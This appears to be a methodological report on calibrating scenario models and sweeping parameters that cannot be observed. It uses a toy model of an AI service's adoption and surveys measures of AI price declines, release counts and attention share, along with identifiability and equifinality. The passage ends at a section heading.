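# Scenario models with swept parameters: calibrating on what can be observed, varying what cannot

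## What it means to sweep a parameter

A scenario model is a set of equations, or a simulation program, that turns assumptions about the present and the future into a path for some quantity, such as the number of homes with solar panels or the share of a kind of work that software does. Scenario planners do something similar in prose. They pick the few factors that best distinguish possible futures and write a story for each future. *Polyscene* (2026), a paper on scenario planning, uses Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's definition of a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that focuses attention on causal processes and decision points.

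In a typical example, *LLM-Assisted Behavioural and Scenario Augmentation for Agent-Based Energy Adoption Models* (2026) starts from one baseline that agrees with past data and adds six scenarios. Each changes only inputs the model already had, such as the size of a government grant, the interest rate on loans, the growth of electricity prices or the future cost of solar panels. The stated purpose is to explore policies, not to forecast.

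A *driver* is an input that changes over time and can be measured, such as the cost of a solar panel. (*Polyscene* uses "scenario driver" more loosely, for any factor that distinguishes one future from another.) A *structural parameter* sets how much one thing affects another in the model's equations, such as how strongly a fall in panel cost raises adoption. The modeller assumes it stays the same when the drivers change. Its value can't be looked up like a price, but it can sometimes be estimated from past data. If neither direct measurement nor the available data can determine its value, it is an *unobservable parameter*, and the modeller has to decide how to handle it.

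Modellers usually fix each unobservable parameter at a best guess, run the model once and publish the result as a *point forecast*, a single predicted value or date. In a *sweep*, they instead run the model many times, each time with different values of those parameters from stated ranges, and report the whole set of runs, called the *ensemble*.

### A small model with invented numbers

Suppose that an AI service does a share s of some kind of work. All the numbers that follow are invented, and they describe no real service. Each year the log-odds of the share, ln(s/(1−s)), rise by an amount G:

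G = b ln(c) + g r + k a

Log-odds are a convenient scale for shares. A share of 20% has odds of 1 to 4, so its log-odds are the natural logarithm of one quarter, or −1.386. A share of 50% has even odds, so its log-odds are zero. When log-odds rise at a steady rate, the share follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again near 100%, which it can never pass.

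| Symbol | Meaning | Value | Kind of input |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | factor by which the price falls each year | 5 | driver |
| r | new releases a year | 7 | driver |
| a | the service's share of public attention | 0.2 | driver |
| b | effect of falling prices on growth | unknown | unobservable parameter |
| g | effect of each release | unknown | unobservable parameter |
| k | effect of attention | unknown | unobservable parameter |

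In the single year on record, the share rose from 10% to 20%. Its log-odds therefore rose from −2.197 to −1.386, and G was 0.81. The log-odds must rise another 1.386 for the share to reach 50%, so the point forecast is 1.386/0.81 = 1.7 years if the drivers stay as they are.

This calculation needed only the joint effect of b, g and k, not their separate values. The separate values matter when a driver changes. Suppose the price falls by a factor of 2 a year from now on, instead of 5, with releases and attention as before. One modeller guesses b = 0.2, g = 0.05 and k = 0.7, and gets 2.2 years. Another guesses b = 0.4, g = 0.01 and k = 0.5, and gets 3.1 years. Both sets of guesses reproduce the year on record, so the record cannot be used to tell which modeller is right.

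Some wrong guesses do far more harm than others, and published models offer little protection against the harmful ones. *Choosing What to Calibrate and What to Estimate in Structural Models* (Alegre Canton, 2026) notes that economists who fix some parameters and estimate the others often choose which to fix by following earlier studies or for computational convenience. In a well-known model of how monetary policy conveys information, errors of a few percent in the fixed values overturn the qualitative conclusion under some of these choices, while errors of similar size barely move it under the most robust one. Readers can't tell from a point forecast how sensitive it is to such errors.

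### The procedure in five steps

1. **Measure the drivers.** In the small model these are the fall in price, the number of releases and the share of attention.
2. **List what nobody can measure.** Here the list is b, g and k. Writing it down is less trivial than it sounds, because a parameter that a modeller copied from an older model can easily pass for a fact.
3. **Set a range for each item on the list.** Take 0 to 0.5 for b, 0 to 0.12 for g and 0 to 4 for k. These ranges are wide: at the top of its range, each parameter would let one driver account for roughly the whole of the year's growth by itself.
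4. **Run the model across the ranges and discard the runs that contradict the record.** With all three parameters at the top of their ranges, the share ends the recorded year at 56%, when in fact it ended at 20%. That run goes. So does the run with every parameter in the middle of its range, which ends at 27%; a midpoint is not automatically a sensible guess.
5. **Read what is left.** Among the runs that reproduce the record, the time to reach 50% under the slower price fall goes from 1.7 years to 3.9.

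In the last result, price is the only driver that changed, so every surviving run has a new growth rate of 0.81 − 0.92b, where 0.92 is the difference between ln 5 and ln 2. With b at zero, prices never mattered and the slowdown does not lengthen the wait. With b at 0.5, prices accounted for nearly all the growth and the wait more than doubles. The other two parameters affect the answer only by limiting the values b can take. Neither modeller could have learned from a single best guess that the way to narrow this answer is to study how customers respond to prices, and that they can leave the effect of releases alone.

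The width of the ensemble depends on both the equation and the parameter ranges. A range of 0 to 0.3 for b would have cut the longest wait to 2.6 years, even with no new information about the world. The spread alone also doesn't give the probability of any date within it.

### Three uses of the word "calibration"

In modelling, *calibration* means setting a model's parameters so that its output agrees with observations. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud in instant payments, calibrates the share of active mules, the accounts that receive stolen money and pass it on. The procedure adjusts that share until the simulated rate of full refunds matches the 2025 figure of 0.0573, which gives a share of 0.0830 within a bracket from 0.0820 to 0.0840. That bracket is not a suitable range for a sweep because it reflects how finely the procedure searched, and *PixSim* states that its brackets are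 "not confidence intervals". A very different mule share might match the refund rate equally well if other parts of the simulator changed with it.

Some economists use "calibrated" to mean nearly the opposite. Alegre Canton calls a parameter calibrated when the researcher holds it fixed while estimating the others, and uses "estimation" for choosing parameters to match data. When a paper describes a model as calibrated, a reader therefore has to check whether the parameter values were chosen to match the data.

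Forecasters use "calibrated" in another sense. A forecaster is well calibrated if events to which she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. This is a property of her track record of stated probabilities, so her model can match past data closely even if her probabilities are badly off. A match to a single year, as in the small model, is no evidence of whether a forecaster's probabilities are well calibrated.

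This report uses *calibration scenario* to mean one run that agrees with the observed record and is conditional on stated values of the unobservable parameters, though the term is not an established one. In the small model, for example, if b = 0.2, g = 0.05 and k = 0.7, and if the price falls by a factor of 2 a year from now on, the share reaches half in 2.2 years. The "if" clauses are part of the result, because without them the 2.2 years would be a point forecast again.

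The same kind of condition applies to the technique in *Event Signature Transfer* (2026), which adds the effect of an expected event to a forecast by copying the response to a similar past event. The analyst has to judge whether the event will matter, which past episode resembles it, what period that episode covered, and how strong, how delayed and how long the new response will be. The paper describes its output as conditional on those judgments and makes no claim about how likely the event is. Setting the strength to zero leaves the original forecast unchanged.

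### Bankes's distinction

The case for using models in this way owes much to Steven Bankes, who worked at RAND, a policy research institute. *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (Bankes, 1993) distinguishes two uses of models that people often confuse. A *consolidative* model combines what people know about a system and stands in for that system, so users treat its output as a prediction. An *exploratory* model helps users work out what various assumptions imply. As the web guide *exploratory modelling* notes, a consolidative model produces one result, perhaps with an error band, while an exploratory model produces a separate result for each assumption.

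The same equation can be used as a stand-in for the market or for exploration. Someone who plans around the small model's estimate of 1.7 years is using it as a stand-in. Exploratory use gives the range of 1.7 to 3.9 years and the reason it is that wide.

In *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, an earlier paper for the US Army, Bankes (1992) used experiment to judge whether a model can legitimately stand in for the real system. Digital wind tunnels and simulations of nuclear explosions work, despite being enormous programs, some in old programming languages, because engineers can compare their predictions with what happens. Models of wars and economies are harder to check because nobody can stage a world war several times to settle a disputed parameter, and historical data are often too thin. Theories are also immature, starting conditions are guesswork, and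 in a nonlinear model a modest error in the inputs can become a very large one in the output.

Bankes illustrates the danger with a fable. The Joint Chiefs of Staff commission the definitive combat simulation. It grows to several million lines of code with hundreds of thousands of input parameters, and setting up a run takes so much work that only a few cases ever get done. Now and then someone finds that a small change in an input has a large effect on the outcome of the battle. Eventually the project becomes too unwieldy to continue, and work begins on its successor. The added detail made the simulation look more realistic but no more testable.

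For models that fail experimental validation, Bankes proposed treating each run as an experiment on the model, with a result of the form "if we assume X, then Y follows". A predictive modeller does a little sensitivity analysis at the end, if time allows, to check how much outputs change when inputs do. In exploratory work, by contrast, the range of outcomes is a central result.

A conditional statement can be true but useless. "If b = 0.5, the share takes 3.9 years to reach half" follows from the arithmetic whether or not any real service grows as the equation describes, and events cannot prove a modeller wrong who never claims to predict. Bankes concedes that the outputs of a model that cannot predict have no particular meaning for policy on their own, and that somebody has to argue for their relevance from outside the model. Bankes also recommends trying several models and looking for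 conclusions that hold in every plausible one. This does constrain what a modeller can conclude, though it depends on who decides what is plausible. Sweeping b, g and k explores one equation thoroughly but does not test any rival equation.

### Labelling each input by how it is known

If results are conditional on inputs, readers need to see which inputs came from measurement and which came from the modeller's head. Some authors now attach a label to each one. Besanson (2026), in *The Data Hydration Gap*, models why separate teams in a large company put too little work into data that other teams could reuse, and sorts the model's seven parameters under three headings:

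- **Observed** (three parameters). The number of teams is one, with a range of 5 to 20. Another is the cost of making data general enough to share, for which the measurable proxy is the hours spent on standardisation relative to the hours spent on building.
- **Inferred** (three). The value of one team's data to the others has a range of 0.2 to 0.6, and the proxy is how often teams request data from each other.
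- **Illustrative** (one). This is the extent to which making data reusable also improves its quality. It runs from 0.1 to 0.3 by assumption, because measuring it would take a comparison of data quality before and after standardisation.

Besanson also names the obstacle to measuring each parameter properly. The request rate, for instance, depends on how reusable the data already are, so a low rate need not mean that the data have little value. The paper accurately calls its results "model-implied scenario outputs". "Observed" there means that a company could read the number off its own records; the baseline describes a representative large enterprise, not a real one. The labelling is worth copying, but it does not prevent arithmetic errors. The paper gives the socially best level of reusability as about 0.58, but the fraction printed beside that figure works out at about 10, on a scale that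 ends at 1, so the results are not safe to reuse.

In the small model, c, r and a would be labelled "observed" if their values came from real price lists, release notes and surveys. The three unobservable parameters would all be labelled "illustrative". A trial in which the company cut its price in some regions but not others could change b's label to "inferred" and narrow its range.

*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026), a later paper on competition between AI companies, adds a useful fourth label, "observable in principle". The label covers, among other things, any gap between the speed and reliability an AI provider gives its own products and what it gives rivals who rent the same model. Auditors could measure that gap by sending identical requests through both channels. As of April 2026 there was no systematic public data on it, so the paper's figures for it come from its scenario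 model.

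## Measuring the observed drivers

In the small model, the price fell by a factor of 5 a year, and the service had 7 releases a year and held a fifth of public attention. Several real-world figures have been published for the price decline and the release rate, but they differ widely, mostly because people measured different things. There is no agreed measure of the share of public attention.

### Cost decline

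Providers sell access to language models by the *token*, a word or part of a word, and they publish their prices, so price per token is the easiest cost to track. Fresh input, output and *cached* input (text that the model has recently processed, billed at a discount) each have their own rate. For a coding agent at its low effort setting, *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) gives cached input as 89.9% of the tokens but 26.8% of the bill, and output as 3.6% of the tokens but 53.6% of the bill. Tracking only input prices would therefore miss more than half of this agent's bill.

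The result depends far more on what the modeller holds constant. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, matched 21,024 posted prices to benchmark scores and measured the fall in price from January 2025 to July 2026 in two ways. Tracking each model's price from month to month gives a fall of 7% a year. Estimating how price varies with capability, and using that to track the price of a given level of capability, gives about 40%. The two differ because companies seldom cut the price of a model already on sale, and instead release a better one at much the same price. The 40% figure is also uncertain. It corresponds to a fall of 0.51 a year in the logarithm of the price, and other defensible ways of scoring capability give falls of between 0.34 and 0.89.

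Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, found much larger price falls by tracking only the cheapest model that reached a fixed score. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 33% on a set of PhD-level science questions and cost $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, a small model, Phi 4, scored 53% for $0.12. Those two prices imply a 27-fold fall each year, while Epoch AI's trend line through the successive cheapest models gives 40-fold. Across six benchmarks and many score levels, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The models were released between November 2021 and February 2025, and Epoch AI cautioned that the fastest falls, all from the latest year, might not persist.

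Long-run totals need the same care. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports a 600-fold fall in token prices over 2020–2026 and a halving time of 1.10 years for economy models. Halving every 1.10 years for six years gives only a 44-fold fall, so the two figures can't describe the same series.

None of these measures accounts for how many tokens a model uses. Reasoning models write out long workings before they answer, so an answer can cost more even when each token costs less. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore multiplied token prices by the tokens each model used on a benchmark, and estimated how that cost fell at a fixed score. For models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, it fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They attribute the difference from Epoch AI's figure to counting tokens, covering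 a later period and including almost ten times as many models per benchmark. Rates varied widely around their average. On the science questions, the cost fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest.

A customer, though, wants finished work, and a failed attempt costs money too. Manoharan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Task-to-Model Optimization for Enterprise LLM Coding Assistants*, define the expected cost of a completed task as

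C + (1 − P)(F + W)

where C is the cost of one attempt by a cheap model, P its chance of success, F the cost of redoing the task on a stronger model, and W the cost of the developer's lost time. With invented numbers, take C = $1, P = 60%, F = $4 and W = $6. The expected cost is $5, which is more than the $4 of going straight to the stronger model. If the cheap model's token price now halves, the expected cost falls to $4.50. A 50% cut in the price per token has become a 10% cut in the price per completed task.

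There is little evidence on the trend in that second price. Zhu built three series by multiplying token prices by the number of output tokens each model used on a fixed set of tests. Two rise, by 0.31 and 0.79 a year in logs, and the third, which starts in March 2026, falls by 0.48. All the intervals include zero. Zhu also withdrew the per-task result in the paper's first version. The token counts came from a single measurement in summer 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. According to Zhu, Emberson and Roodman's underlying report follows the cheapest route to a given level of performance across models and settings. Zhu's per-task data cover only 14 of the 87 models on that route, too few to test the reported decline.

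In the small model, these differences directly change b, the effect of falling prices. The first modeller guessed b = 0.2 with c = 5, so price contributed 0.2 × ln(5) = 0.32 to the year's growth in log-odds. With c = 50, ln(c) is 3.9, and b has to drop to 0.08 to make the same contribution.

| Basis of the measure | Yearly fall | ln(c) | b for the same contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model's own token price (Zhu) | 1.07-fold | 0.07 | 4.6 |
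| Token price at given capability, all models on sale (Zhu) | 1.7-fold | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Cost of a benchmark run at a given score (Gundlach and colleagues) | 5- to 10-fold | 1.6 to 2.3 | 0.20 to 0.14 |
| Cheapest route to given performance (Epoch AI, 2026) | 13-fold | 2.6 | 0.13 |
| Token price of the cheapest model at a given score (Epoch AI, median) | 50-fold | 3.9 | 0.08 |

Every row fits the recorded year equally well. Errors arise when a modeller takes b from a study that used one measure and c from a study that used another. Combining b = 0.2 with c = 50 shortens the time until the share reaches 50% from 1.7 years to 1.1, and combining b = 0.08 with c = 5 lengthens it to 2.2. The range for b also depends on the measure. Its upper end of 0.5 is the value at which price accounts for roughly all of the growth when c is 5. The equivalent value is 0.21 when c is 50, and 1.6 on Zhu's capability-adjusted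 measure.

Even the sign of ln(c) is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the newest frontier models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because those models are bigger and reason at greater length. The price therefore rises for a customer who always buys the best model, but falls for one who is content with last year's quality. These customers can also pay very different amounts. At list prices of 6 October 2026, the baseline agent in *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) cost $0.055 per task with the model GLM and $8.46 with GPT-6 Astra.

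In a model of how much work software takes over, the relevant price is that of a completed task at the required quality, compared with what a person would charge. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, capped AI spending at fractions of human cost, from a quarter down to one thirty-second, and found that the length of task AI could handle grew just as fast under the caps. This seems to conflict with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that about half the measured progress on the science questions was associated with higher spending. The tasks differ, so both may be right, but a modeller would need to check before applying either result to a new kind of work.

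### Release cadence

It is easy to date a model release but hard to decide what counts as one. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* reports that companies, scientists and hobbyists create tens of thousands of AI models a month. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts only notable models, meaning those that are highly cited, widely used, costly to train, historically significant or the best of their time, and found 70 for 2023. It also counts training runs instead of products, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are one model, since R1 is V3 with further training. Of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations in training, only 156 passed the notability test.

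Counting only the releases that took first place gives a much smaller number. Epoch AI's 2026 count has 17 changes of lead from February 2024 to June 2026, about seven a year, with a median tenure of about seven weeks. That happens to match r in the small model. But a change of lead can reflect a very small improvement. Stanford HAI (2026) reports ratings from Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. In March 2026 Anthropic led with 1,503, followed by xAI with 1,495, Google with 1,494 and OpenAI with 1,481. Under the usual formula for such ratings, Anthropic's 8-point lead over xAI means voters prefer its answer about 51% of the time.

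Some releases matter a great deal to buyers without setting a record, so a count of record-setters would miss them. In Zhu's index, the biggest monthly fall in the price of capability came in September 2025. GPT-5 nano accounted for 43% of that fall and GPT-5 mini for another 21%, and both were cheaper versions of OpenAI's flagship at the time. Each of these launches also affects two drivers, because it lowers c's price and adds one to r, and a model that doesn't correct for this overlap will count the launch twice.

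The effect of a release on demand also varies. MIT FutureTech describes work by Andrey Fradkin and coauthors on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can easily switch between models. Claude Sonnet 3.7 sharply reduced use of Claude Sonnet 3.5, an older model from the same company, but took few or no users from rivals. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok Code Fast 1 gained users quickly while other models lost little use, which suggests that they added new demand. Many customers stayed with old models. A lead in usage lasted a few months, compared with seven weeks for a lead in the performance rankings.

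The small model tracks how much of a kind of work the service does, so a release that brings in new work should count in full, and one that only moves existing customers from one version to the next should count for nothing. A plain tally gives both the same weight, which makes the fitted g an average over the mix of releases in the recorded year. If next year's mix differs, g will be wrong even if the tally is right. The OpenRouter evidence can't establish the proper weights, because it covers developers on one marketplace, whose habits may not resemble those of a hospital or a law firm.

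### Attention share

Nobody has settled what it means for an AI service to hold a fifth of public attention, so the modeller has to choose a proxy, and four are common.

A count of users is the simplest measure. It gives the same weight to someone who tried the service once and someone who works in it all day, and it jumps when something new appears. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites one such jump: when ChatGPT gained image generation in 2025, more than 130 million people made over 700 million images in a week. That is about five images each, and the count doesn't show how many of those people came back.

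Hours of use are a closer measure, but they may fall as reliance grows, because a better tool can finish a job in less time. They also leave out people who read or hear about the service without using it.

Traffic, whether measured in visits or tokens, has the opposite fault, because much of it involves no human attention. In the coding test described earlier, nine-tenths of the tokens were cached input, which is text the agent was reprocessing as it worked.

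The fourth stand-in is the share of published content that AI wrote. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated it in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* by sampling 5.1 million pages from archived web crawls and correcting for errors in the software that detects AI text. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text (95% interval 22.9% to 24.4%). The share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

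That interval is narrow, but it measures what people and companies put online rather than what gets attention, and most pages have few readers. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites into six tiers by how many well-linked sites link to them. In the most central tier, which includes Wikimedia and the European Union, 11.6% of pages had AI text. In the least central, which includes dog-walkers and roofing contractors, 27.5% did. The other tiers fell in between, so any weighting of the tiers by readership must give a figure between 11.6% and 27.5%. That range is more than ten times as wide as the published interval, but it better represents the uncertainty in a model of attention.

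The measure still counts a page in full if a person wrote it and an AI tidied it up, and it omits private chats and anything behind a login. It also doesn't separate one company's service from others. The AI share of all pages can follow a different trend from the AI share of new ones. Visokay and colleagues cite a study by the firm Graphite in which the AI share of new English-language articles stayed roughly flat from early 2025 to early 2026, just when the AI share of all pages was rising fastest.

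For the small model, whose a is 0.2, the first modeller's k = 0.7 makes attention contribute 0.14 to the year's growth. For attention to contribute the same amount, k would have to be 1.2 if a were 0.116, or about 0.5 if a were 0.275. These differences are small compared with those for price. The larger worry is that a modeller may switch stand-ins without noticing, fitting k to a share of users and then projecting a share of web pages.

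### Carrying a driver forward

A scenario also needs future values of each driver, and modelers usually assume a constant yearly rate of change. Zheng and colleagues do this in a model that runs to 2045 and compares the cost of storing AI-generated images with the cost of regenerating them on request. They assume the price of computing power on graphics chips falls by 30% a year. Measuring each chip's computing power at the lowest numerical precision it supports would give 41%, but they chose the slower rate as the more conservative one. Over 20 years, the price falls 1,250-fold at the first rate and 38,000-fold at the second, so the choice of measure changes the final price thirtyfold.

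Rates also change. The same paper lists the price of magnetic tape per terabyte: $46.90 in 2013, $15.70 in 2017, $11.30 in 2021 and $10.40 in 2025. The price fell 24% a year over the first four years, 8% a year over the next four and 2% a year over the last four. AI prices have also fallen unevenly. Two months account for half of the fall in Zhu's index, and the index didn't fall at all from January to July 2026. Gundlach and colleagues attribute some of the decline in AI prices to shrinking profit margins, and that part may end because competition can't reduce margins indefinitely. They estimate that better algorithms account for a decline of about 3-fold a year.

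*Wright's law* ties the price to experience instead of the calendar. Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer, observed in 1936 that the cost of an aircraft fell by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. As an equation,

price = A × Q^(−w)

where Q is cumulative output, A is the price of the first unit, and w sets how fast the price falls. A fall of 20% per doubling corresponds to w = 0.32.

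When cumulative output grows at a steady rate, Wright's law and a constant yearly fall give the same price path, so the record can't be used to tell them apart. Their predictions differ once the growth rate changes. Suppose the small model's service had doubled its cumulative output twice in the recorded year. The 5-fold fall in price is then a 2.24-fold fall per doubling. If output slows to one doubling a year, c drops to 2.24, and with b = 0.2 the wait until the share reaches half grows from 1.7 years to 2.1. With a constant yearly fall, the wait would have stayed at 1.7 years. One difficulty with Wright's law is that low prices raise sales just as experience lowers costs, so w may partly reflect demand. Another is that it requires figures for cumulative output, which are much harder to find for an AI service than its price list.

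Whichever rule the modeller picks, the projection will miss by some amount, and past misses can show how large that amount tends to be. J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond turned this into a method in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016). They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, so that each year it moves by an average amount plus a random shock. A forecaster estimates the average from the last m yearly changes and projects it τ years ahead. If K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, the variance of the forecast error is

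K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from error in the estimated average. Because that error repeats every year, the second term grows with the square of the horizon. The two terms are equal when τ = m, so when the forecast horizon is longer than the data record, most of the forecast error comes from the estimated trend.

Farmer and Lafond then used historical costs for 53 technologies to measure how large such errors were. For each technology, they made forecasts from successive past dates, using the data available at the time, and compared them with the costs that followed. They divided each error by the technology's own K to put the errors on one scale, then pooled them. The pooled errors were larger than the formula implies, because a year of unusually fast improvement tends to be followed by another. They added a parameter for this persistence, which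 widens the bands.

Suppose the small model's price had five years of data behind it, with an average fall of 5-fold a year and K = 0.5. The formula then gives a standard deviation of 0.55 for the error in the log price one year ahead, so a band of one standard deviation either way runs from a 2.9-fold fall to an 8.6-fold one. Three years ahead, the central forecast is a 125-fold fall and the band runs from about 42-fold to 370-fold. Real AI prices have shorter records. K can barely be estimated from two or three yearly changes, so the modeller would have to borrow a value from technologies with longer records and hope that AI prices behave like them.

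The choice of trend line affects projected release counts more than yearly noise does. Epoch AI made three projections of the number of notable models in 2030 from the same historical record, which includes only models with known training compute. If the count keeps rising by three or four a year, there will be 68. If it grows by 18% a year, the rate since 2010, there will be 162. The third projection, 310, uses the 25% growth rate of 2010–2021 and assumes that the slight drop since then only reflects late reporting.

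An observed driver therefore needs a range in the sweep, just as an unobservable parameter does, once the modeller has decided which quantity the model is about. Unlike the range for an unobservable parameter, this one can come from data: past forecast errors for c, competing interpretations of the record for r, and the spread between central and obscure websites for a. New data can also narrow the range, as next year's price list will give the actual value of c but not of b.

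## Why some parameters cannot be read off the data

A modeller has to infer b, the effect of falling prices on growth, from how the share moved, because price lists don't include it. A parameter is *identifiable* if unlimited, error-free data of the kind available would determine a single value for it. If two values of the parameter would produce exactly the same data, collecting more won't help, and the modeller needs a different kind of data.

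A parameter is identifiable if different values would produce different data, but the actual record may still be too short or too noisy to show the difference. More data, or more accurate data, would then help. It would not help if different values produced the same data. Both problems leave the modeller with a wide range of possible values, so it is easy to mistake one for the other and spend money on the wrong remedy.

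### Three perfect fits to one year

With the small model's drivers filled in, any values that satisfy the following equation reproduce the recorded year:

1.61b + 7g + 0.2k = 0.81

One equation with three unknowns has infinitely many solutions. The three most extreme give all the credit to a single driver.

| Explanation | Fitted value | Years to 50% if drivers hold | If the yearly price fall slows to 2-fold | If releases halve |
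|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price alone | b = 0.50 | 1.7 | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| Releases alone | g = 0.116 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Attention alone | k = 4.05 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Suppose the drivers stay the same and the share reaches 50% after 1.7 years. The forecast was right, but that is no evidence about what drives growth, because all three explanations predicted this. More years with the same drivers would not help, because each year gives the same equation.

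A year in which only one driver changed would make it possible to estimate that driver's effect. Suppose that in some later year the price falls only 2-fold, releases and attention stay as they were, and growth drops to 0.58. Price must account for the 0.23 drop in growth, so 0.92b = 0.23 and b = 0.25. Price therefore accounted for 0.40 of the original 0.81 growth, or about half. The price-only fit implied growth of 0.35 for that year and the other two fits implied 0.81, so all three were wrong. Releases and attention account for the rest of the original growth in unknown proportions, and separating them would take a year in which only one of them changes.

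Such clean years are rare. If the company had also cut its releases from seven to five, the releases-only fit would have implied growth of 5 × 0.116 = 0.58, which is what happened. Setting b = 0.25, with attention supplying the rest, would have implied the same growth. Drivers often move together, as when a company launches a cheaper model.

Noise can spoil even a clean year. Suppose each year's growth figure comes from a survey and has a standard error of 0.1. The difference between two years then has a standard error of 0.14, and the estimate of b has one of 0.15. Two standard errors either side of 0.25 cover the whole range from 0 to 0.5, so the modeller has learned very little, although b is identifiable. More years would help, but slowly: it would take about ten at each rate of price fall to bring the error on b down to 0.05. The size of the change matters too. If the price fall had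 slowed only from 5-fold to 4-fold, the standard error on b would have been 0.63. (Short records also featured in the dispute over the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress.)

### Learning about electric trucks from diesel prices

*Cheaper is not enough* (Irannezhad, Hosseini and Hensher, 2026) projects how fast battery and hydrogen trucks will replace diesel ones in Australia by 2050. Its model uses an exponent, γ, to represent how strongly truck buyers respond to cost. If one type of truck has a 10% lower lifetime cost, it becomes (1/0.9)^γ times as attractive. But hardly anyone bought a zero-emission truck between 2010 and 2023, the years with data, so there were almost no choices between diesel and electric to study.

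The researchers used diesel trucks instead. Diesel rose from 1.30 Australian dollars a litre in 2010 to about 2.00 in 2023. Fuel makes up about a third of the operating cost of an articulated truck, which pulls a trailer, but only about a tenth of that of a rigid truck, so the price rise increased the operating cost of articulated trucks by a larger proportion. The two fleets' responses give γ = 4.73, which means that a 10% lower lifetime cost makes a truck about 65% more attractive. As in the small model's year of slower price falls, one factor changed, but here the researchers could also compare two groups that it affected differently.

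The model matches the record closely, with average errors of 0.9% to 2.2% on diesel use, freight carried and truck numbers. All three explanations in the small model also matched their record, so a close fit is not enough to establish γ. Estimating γ also requires informative variation in price, but the model replaces the diesel price with a smooth trend that differs from the real yearly price by 15.7% on average. The estimate therefore depends on one long rise and ignores the many ups and downs around it. It may also include the effect of anything else that gradually favoured one class of truck over the same 14 years. Irannezhad and colleagues acknowledge that applying γ to the choice between diesel and electric is an extrapolation. An operator who knows diesel well may respond differently to the price of an unfamiliar technology.

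They tested how much this matters by setting γ to 2.5 and to 7.5. Under current policy, the zero-emission share of new truck sales over 2027–2050 rose only from 57.9% to 61.7%. The gain from a package of subsidies, higher road charges and a carbon price doubled, from 3.3 percentage points to 6.7. Uncertainty about γ therefore has a much larger proportional effect on the package's estimated gain than on the baseline.

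Data on diesel trucks could not be used to estimate another parameter, the time operators will take to trust that there are enough charging stations. Australia's first open-access charging network for trucks was still under construction in 2026. Irannezhad and colleagues assumed five years and tested values from two to ten. As the assumed time rose across that range, the zero-emission share fell from 64.4% to 53.3%, the largest effect of any assumption they tested, and the year in which battery articulated trucks become as attractive as diesel ones moved from 2029 to 2034. They recommend asking Australian operators about their choices and checking γ against truck sales in Norway or Sweden, where zero-emission trucks already sell. Both would provide a kind of data that another decade of diesel records would not.

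### Equifinality

Hydrologists, who model how rain becomes river flow, face a similar problem even though they have far longer records. Beven (2005), in *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis*, argues that many parameter sets, and many different models, reproduce a record acceptably and that modellers can't easily reject any of them. The term *equifinality* has long been used in the study of landforms, where quite different processes can produce similar landscapes. Equifinality is looser than non-identifiability because the fits need only be about equally good and may come from entirely different models.

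Hydrologists add processes to their models to test ideas about them, and each process brings new parameters, usually without new measurements to set them. Errors can also cancel out. If a model gives too little river flow at the end of a dry spell, a modeller can correct it by assuming that more rain fell than the gauges recorded. That may leave too much water in the model's soil, which the modeller can offset by assuming less rain in later storms. The flows now match, but the rainfall figures may be wrong. Beven concludes that even a model with perfect equations would be subject to equifinality, because its inputs and the measurements used to check it contain errors.

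Standard statistical methods can hide the fact that many parameter sets fit the data about equally well. If a model's errors are independent and normally distributed, the likelihood of a parameter set is proportional to its error variance raised to the power −T/2, where T is the number of observations. Suppose two parameter sets have error variances that differ by 1%, which is too small a difference to matter to a hydrologist. Over 1,000 daily observations, the set with the smaller variance has a likelihood about 145 times higher. The modeller then reports a single best set with a tiny margin of error. Beven objects that this reasoning assumes the model is correct. *Equifinality, data assimilation, and uncertainty estimation in mechanistic modelling* (Freer and Beven, 2001) instead uses a procedure called GLUE, which keeps every set that fits acceptably.

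Beven makes an exception for real-time forecasting, such as flood warnings, where forecasters keep correcting the model with new measurements. They need an accurate forecast and an estimate of its error, but they don't need a realistic account of the catchment. Someone who uses the small model only to forecast next year's share, with the drivers unchanged, is in the same position.

Khatami, Peel and colleagues (2019), in *Equifinality and Flux Mapping*, note that the same record of river flow can result from rain falling faster than the soil absorbs it, or from rain landing on ground that is already soaked. The difference matters when people want to intervene, because loosening compacted soil might reduce flooding in the first case and do little in the second. When the record doesn't settle which model is right, researchers may choose one out of habit. Khatami and colleagues cite research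 by Addor and Melsen in which the institution of a study's first author was a clear predictor of which hydrological model the study used.

They also describe a case in which new measurements helped. Ebel and Loague simulated one catchment under five sets of starting and boundary conditions and scored the results on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. For river flow, the five scored between 0.66 and 0.82. For underground water pressure at three locations, four of the five scored below zero. The fifth had scored 0.76 on river flow, so the set that best matched river flow was one of the four that scored below zero on pressure. New measurements don't always help this much. Beven reports that measurements from many points within a catchment have done disappointingly little to reduce equifinality in models of rainfall and river flow.

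### The Lucas critique

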